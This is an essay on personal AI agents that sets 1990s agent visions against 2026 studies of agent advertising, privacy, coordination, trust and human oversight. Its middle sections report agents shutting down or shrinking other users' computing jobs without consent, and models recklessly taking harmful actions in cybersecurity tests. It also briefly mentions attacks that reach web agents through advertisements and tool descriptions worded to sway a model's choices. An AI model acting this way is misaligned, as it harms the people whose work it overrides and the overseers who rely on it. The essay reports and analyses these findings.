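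In *My Problem with Agents*, which criticized Negroponte and Maes by name, Jaron Lanier argued that outsiders could influence an agent even if its owner wanted nothing from its user. He predicted that advertising agencies would become "counter-agent agencies" that learned how agents worked internally and designed offers to attract them, "like flowers wooing bees", while ordinary people who lacked this knowledge became invisible. He also disputed Negroponte and Maes's claim that agents would give disadvantaged people the kind of staff only the rich could afford. Lanier replied that truly disadvantaged people needed food and shelter, and he doubted that agents would help even the middle class. He also feared that people would simplify their own lives to suit the agent's categories, and then credit the agent with understanding them.

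Researchers have begun to study the counter-agent business. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures servers that deliver advertisements to AI agents. It also cites other work on whether the wording of a tool's description biases a model towards choosing it, which would let an advertiser succeed without persuading a person.

### What the butler knows

An agent that can plan a child's party has information about the family's address, budget and friends. In his June 1994 *Wired* column, *Less Is More*, Negroponte worried about "tattletale" agents located out in the network. In March 1995, in *000 000 111*, he distinguished agents that stay at home, on a wrist or in a pocket from agents that travel the network on their owner's behalf.

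The home agent would listen to a stream of broadcast information and pick out whatever its owner might like. Since the whole stream arrived regardless of what the agent picked, nobody outside would learn its choices, and its owner could keep it more or less sealed. The travelling agent would carry messages and look for interesting things and people, so it would have to take some knowledge of its owner with it. Negroponte wanted such agents to be tamper-proof and warned of "agent-napping". He admitted that this sounded silly, but predicted that courts would have to decide whether agents could testify against their owners.

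The division works well for reading the news but badly for most of what people now want agents to do. An agent cannot reserve a restaurant table without giving the restaurant some information. Many current assistants also run on their makers' computers, so even a private question goes to the company. If the company keeps a record, a court can order the company to produce it and may not need anything like testimony from the agent. A human butler, by contrast, might forget or refuse to talk. Maes's plan to let users approve each disclosure would limit what other sites received, but would not by itself stop a company from keeping what users had told its own agent.

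Agent-napping, too, no longer requires capturing the program. *Ads for Agents* cites a work on attacks that reach web agents through advertisements, carried out by people who cannot see inside the agent. Lanier had assumed that counter-agents would need that inside knowledge.

Negroponte's column also described a less noticeable loss of privacy. He wrote that electronic agents would spread rumours far more efficiently than cooks, maids and chauffeurs, and that a video rental chain, a credit card company and a telephone company could pool their records in a few keystrokes. Marketers at the time used people's past purchases to guess what they wanted. Negroponte hoped that in future people could tell an agent what they wanted, and it would tell the marketplace anonymously.

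People now tell machines what they want in great detail, but advertising systems can use what they say. According to *Monetizing Intelligence*, Google has reported using both the question and the generated answer to choose the advertisements in its AI search summaries, and Microsoft has described using signals from conversations. The advertiser need not receive the conversation itself. Still, Kolt lists personalised marketing among the purposes for which AI agents may use confidential information, and agency law would not let a human agent use a client's information that way.

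### When everyone has an agent

Negroponte also planned for conflicts between residents. Each would have a design amplifier, connected to the others and to larger "host" machines that dealt with matters affecting the whole neighbourhood. If one resident's extension would block another's light or view, the network would flag the conflict, and the two could bargain. One resident might let a neighbour use his roof as a terrace because the rooms below held only services that noise would not disturb. Another might accept an overhang above her entrance because she valued the shelter more than the light. Favours could also pass from A to B to C and eventually back to A. Ordinary zoning rules don't account for these details. Negroponte thought it was relatively easy for a machine to know the geometry, the rules and what people wanted, but harder for it to apply rules in context.

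*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) shows how present-day agents handle similar conflicts, though it was not designed to test Negroponte's idea. It tested five leading models in 77 scenarios where several people depended on one resource, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group food order. In some runs each person had a separate agent that could message the others, and in other runs a single coordinator served everyone. The separate agents produced worse group outcomes than the coordinator in all four settings.

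In the group orders and bookings, one person made a specific request, such as wanting just a side dish or offering to cover more of the lodging bill to make the trip cheaper for the rest. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in between a third and a half of the runs the request was not in the material that agent was working from when it paid. In those runs the final order respected the request 19 to 36 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 56 to 68 percent when the request had arrived. These failures are striking because a personal agent ought to be good at defending a single person's wish.

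With the computing budget, part of the problem was that too few agents acted. When four researchers each had an agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 66 percent of the agents acted at least once, but with sixteen researchers only 10 percent did. Agents running some other models, by contrast, shut down or shrank other people's jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually achieved more in total than runs of the same scenario without it. A good result for the group can therefore hide an agent's failure to protect its user's work.

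Separate agents did much better under suitable rules. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders with Claude Opus 5, 46 percent of the runs kept the request. When they also blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73 percent did. At the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers raised the same model's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for the coordinator. Negroponte's host machines could have enforced such rules, so the results are stronger evidence against unregulated bargaining than against his whole scheme.

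A coordinator would also have to know about everyone's affairs, which is close to the centralised, all-knowing agent that Negroponte disliked. It would also owe loyalty to people who want different things. Paliskara and colleagues chose requests that left room for compromise, but two neighbours arguing over one view may have no compromise available. In that case, a single agent acting for both would have to disappoint one of them.

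## When to trust the agent, and how much to check

An agent that understands its user and has no other loyalties will still make mistakes, so the user has to decide how closely to watch it. In his 1975 book, Negroponte briefly described trust in terms of two of the three models in his scheme: the machine's model of the user, and the machine's estimate of what the user thinks that model contains. He described a deep acquaintance as one in which the two nearly match. Between people, he wrote, this amounts to "a level of confidence and trust".

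Suppose a machine has concluded that a homeowner will spend at most $20,000 on a kitchen, and estimates that she knows this. The two models match. If she asks for marble worktops and explains at length, the machine can tell that she is justifying an exception. But both models are inside the machine, and its estimate of her may be wrong. If she actually thinks it takes her for a big spender, she will put its cheap suggestions down to a lack of imagination, and the match gives her no reason to trust it. Negroponte presumably had in mind parties who are right about each other, in which case his argument runs roughly as follows:

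1. The machine understands the user.
2. The user knows how the machine sees her.
3. The machine can tell that she knows.
4. When two parties understand each other this well, each can trust the other.

If the first three premises hold, the homeowner can predict much of what the machine will do, which is useful. But the fourth premise is weak. A machine that knows her exact budget may still remove a wall that holds up the roof. It may also understand her without being loyal to her. A con artist knows his victim and works hard to make the victim feel understood, and an assistant whose owner takes money from sponsors could do the same.

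People also trust many things that do not understand them. Negroponte's book quotes the psychologist R. L. Gregory, who in 1970 imagined machines that would give answers "without justifications we can understand". Gregory thought some people might trust them anyway, much as they trust cars without knowing how the steering wheel is connected to the front wheels. Drivers rely on a car, though it has no model of them, because cars have steered properly on many earlier journeys and there is a manufacturer to blame if one doesn't.

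### When checking is worth the trouble

Similar reasons apply to agents. Suppose an agent gets 2 percent of grocery orders wrong, a wrong order costs $10 to fix, and checking an order takes a minute of the user's time, worth 50 cents. Unchecked mistakes cost an average of 20 cents an order, so checking costs more than it saves. If the agent is wrong just as often with nonrefundable $2,000 airline tickets, the average loss is $40 a ticket, far more than the 50 cents it costs to check.

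If the airline allows free cancellation for a day, most of that $40 disappears, but only if the traveller notices the mistake in time. People can therefore check reversible actions later, but they still need to check them.

The 2 percent figure needs a source, and an agent's track record is weaker evidence than people might expect. An agent that fails 3 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of getting 100 orders right, so 100 flawless orders are decent evidence that the failure rate is below 3 percent, but no evidence that it is zero. They are also weak evidence of how well the agent would buy airline tickets. Averages are a poor guide when a single mistake could ruin someone, which is a reason to cap what an agent can spend however good its record is.

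Somebody also has to answer for the mistakes that get through. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines delegated work as work that a requester states, an agent carries out and someone checks against the request, and it calls the agent itself accountable for the result. It is hard to see what this could mean in practice, since a program cannot pay compensation or lose its job. Unless a company accepts liability, the user bears the loss.

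Allen Milewski and Steven Lewis drew on research about managers to examine the drawbacks of delegation in *Delegating to Software Agents* (1997). A manager who hands over a task has to explain it, check progress and still answer for the outcome. For a small task, this can take longer than doing it. The same is true of software agents. If an agent saves an hour of work but needs an hour of supervision, it mostly changes the kind of work its user does.

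### Two alarm clocks

Researchers in the 1990s disagreed over whether people should take on this supervision at all. Weiser, who wanted computers to recede into everyday surroundings, debated Negroponte on stage at the Media Lab in front of 700 people. Weiser (1996), in *Open House*, recalled that an actor dressed as a butler introduced the speakers and made snide remarks. He found the butler fun up to a point, but also distracting and intrusive, and he thought much the same of agents.

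Weiser's best example, in his slides for *Does Ubiquitous Computing Need Interface Agents?* (1992), was an aircraft cockpit. He imagined an agent that acts like a co-pilot and calls out "collision, collision, go right and down". He preferred a background display of the surrounding airspace that would keep the pilot constantly aware of other aircraft, so that avoiding them would be as natural as not walking into a wall.

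This matters for trust because a pilot who hears the command has seconds to decide whether to obey it, and nothing to judge it by. With the display, the pilot already has a picture of the situation. The pilot still has to trust the display, since it depends on sensors and software that the pilot can't inspect. The display also helps only someone who is there to look at it, and much of an agent's appeal is that it works while its user is doing something else.

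Negroponte's claim that ubiquitous computing and interface agents were the same idea is easy to test, because he and Weiser both described an alarm clock. In Negroponte's *Digital Fables and Foibles*, the clock rings later if an early flight to Dallas is delayed, and the car service gets the news automatically. Weiser's clock wakes its owner with a tune that hints at the day ahead. The tune is quick and urgent if there is an important meeting at eight, and quiet if nothing is scheduled until noon.

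Both clocks use information from elsewhere, and neither demands much attention, so Negroponte was right that the two ideas overlap. But Weiser's clock only gives its owner a hint, and Weiser pointed out that the owner may know better, for instance because the eight o'clock meeting is a pushover. Negroponte's clock makes the decision itself, so if the report of the delay was wrong, the traveller finds out after the plane has left. Weiser did concede part of the case for agents in his slides, where he wrote that "a good butler is also invisible" and that an agent might be the better model for filtering information and controlling who could reach him.

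Shneiderman's objection was about control and responsibility. *Direct manipulation vs. intelligent agents* reproduces passages in which he doubted that programs could easily work out what users intended, or that vague statements of a goal usually got people what they wanted. Someone who picks visible actions one at a time knows what they have done and can take responsibility for it.

Maes debated Ben Shneiderman in 1997. She saw agents as an addition to direct manipulation for people who had too much to handle by hand. Her earlier agents, for jobs such as sorting email, calculated a confidence level for each prediction, and the user set two thresholds. The agent made a suggestion when its confidence passed the lower threshold and acted when it passed the higher one. This lets trust grow with experience, and it seems a better basis for delegation than Negroponte's matching models. But the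 thresholds only cover how likely the agent is to be right, and the harm a mistake could do matters too. Confidence of 95 percent may be enough for an agent to file a newsletter without asking, but it is certainly not enough to delete a contract.

### Complacency

All these arrangements depend on the user continuing to pay attention. In 1975, Negroponte argued that rooms designed to regulate themselves like a thermostat would ignore context and produce "a complacency hitherto unseen". His example was a sofa that adjusts to the body and, at 10:30 p.m., starts sleep-inducing music and smells.

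His remedy was a house that knew its occupants much better. He described three goals someone might give a house: keep the temperature at 72 degrees Fahrenheit and the humidity at 50 percent, keep the air comfortable, or support the good life as each occupant defines it. Only the last two require much understanding. Anyone can check the first with a thermometer, but it is not obvious how to check the last. A house that understood its occupants well would also make fewer of the annoying mistakes that prompt people to take back control. So the intelligent house he preferred might make people more complacent than the sofa would.

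Lanier feared that people would simplify themselves to suit their agents, a warning he also gave in *Agents of Alienation* (1995). This raises another problem for Negroponte's account of trust, since a machine's model of a person can become more accurate when the person becomes simpler, as well as when the machine learns. For example, someone who watches only what an agent recommends is easy to predict. Lanier had no measurements to support his warning.

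Two of the best-known studies measuring effects of relying on AI came from the Media Lab in 2025. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Nataliya Kosmyna, Maes and colleagues had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), the ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity across networks involved in memory, attention and executive control. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written.

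Tools are meant to save effort, so weaker connectivity while using one is not alarming in itself. How people do without the tool matters more, but the study offers much less evidence on that. Former ChatGPT users remained less engaged when they wrote unaided, but *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that only 18 participants took part in that last session, and some of them were switching from unaided writing to ChatGPT. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, praised the study for opening up the subject but argued that its results could be interpreted more conservatively, which seems right given how small the groups were.

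*PAUSE* describes a 2026 analysis that found a similar pattern in a much larger data set of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems that AI could do for them, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they had retained. Other student habits may have changed over the same years, but this study at least measured learning directly.

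The other Media Lab study, run with OpenAI, was about conversation. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks, or about 11 a day each. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice versions and to different kinds of conversation, then measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Heavier users tended to be lonelier and more dependent, and to socialise less. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the random assignment can't show whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonely people used it more.

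Neither study tested an agent that runs errands, and few people will mind getting worse at ordering groceries. Losing a skill matters more when the user needs it to check the agent's work. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) suggests a "cognitive debt cycle" in which students who keep delegating become less able to do the work alone, and so delegate more. The paper is based on a survey of 299 science and engineering students, which cannot show that this happens because it did not follow their abilities over time. The survey found that more senior students and more experienced users were not automatically more careful.

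Weiser had made a case for thinking less. In *Open House* he compared a beginner at the piano, who thinks about each note, with an artist, who thinks only about the music. The artist can do this because of long practice. A student who hands over essays to an AI assistant from the start stops thinking about the writing without ever having learned to do it.

### What agents must ask about

Present-day personal agents mostly deal with the problem by stopping at certain points to consult the user. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes several. Meta's Muse works towards continuing goals through a browser and connected applications, but asks permission for actions such as sending messages or making purchases. Grok Bot returns to the user when it needs approval, and OpenAI's dots hand back decisions that call for human judgement. It is sensible to stop before messages and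 purchases, because both reach other people and are often hard to undo. The rule is crude, though, because it treats buying a carton of milk and buying a plane ticket alike unless the user can also set a spending limit.

Wu and colleagues want agents to stop less often. They propose a score that subtracts the burden of oversight from the value an agent delivers:

AOI = U − λP

U is the value of the agent's work after running costs, scaled between −1 and 1. P is the user's effort in supervising the agent, relative to doing the job without one, and λ is the weight given to that effort. If U is 0.6 and λ is 0.5, an agent that needs no supervision scores 0.6. If supervising it takes half the effort of doing the job, it scores 0.6 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.35. Asking permission is worthwhile only if it prevents enough mistakes to raise U by more than the weighted effort it adds, much as in the groceries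 example.

Harm alone cannot push U below −1, however severe it is, while the penalty for supervision has no limit. An agent that emptied its user's bank account without needing any supervision would score just above −1, while a useful agent that took four times as much effort to supervise as the job itself would score 0.6 − 2 = −1.4. Wu and colleagues call for guardrails and for people to keep control of consequential decisions, but their score would not reward a designer for putting safety ahead of convenience in the worst cases.

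The worst cases involve more than agents misunderstanding what someone wants. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in cybersecurity tests and concluded that its models had recklessly taken harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of an assigned task, with no sign of goals beyond it.

There is fairly good evidence on how people supervise one kind of agent. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company analysed the use of Claude Code, its programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve every action. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Interruptions increased as well, from 5 percent of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9 percent among experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent,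 usually under a minute.)

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and more reassuring than the survey of students. Programmers also get quick feedback, because bad code often fails when they run it. But interruptions would probably rise even if people paid no more attention than before, because users who have switched approval off can no longer reject a bad action and can only interrupt. The data do not show how many mistakes users missed. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to be those for whom the agent had worked well.

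People supervised agents less on harder tasks. Among actions that agents took through Anthropic's service for outside developers, 87 percent of those on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on the most complex. Approving every step of a long job is tedious, and according to a later Anthropic report, the average Claude Code user spends 20 hours a week using it. The agent makes up for some of this by stopping on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35 percent of stops, while only 11 percent were to get confirmation before acting.

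Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of all actions, or 8,000 in every million, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, and nearly half were in software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version. The figures date from late 2025 and early 2026. Agents that manage people's messages and money may well take a higher proportion of irreversible actions.

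Negroponte has remained cheerful about depending on machines. In *MIT Media Lab Founder On 30 Years Of Being Digital*, which Corporate Board Member published in 2025 from a conversation the previous autumn, the interviewer asked how semi-autonomous agents would change people's relationships with machines and with each other. Negroponte talked mainly about the mobile phone. He called the dependence astonishing and said that "we're all very grateful" for the connection. He said that because phones handle when and where to meet, people have more "prime time" for each other when they meet.

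He was speaking from his own experience, and the heavier chatbot users in the four-week trial reported less contact with other people, though talking to a chatbot for company differs from using a phone to arrange a coffee. His example was using the phone to find the laundry in an unfamiliar neighbourhood. It is easy to trust the phone with that task because a wrong turn wastes only a few minutes, the walker soon notices it, and the phone doesn't need to know much about him. He had never opened ChatGPT. He said he might try it that evening and promised to send a note if it had a huge impact, but the interviewer reported that none had come.
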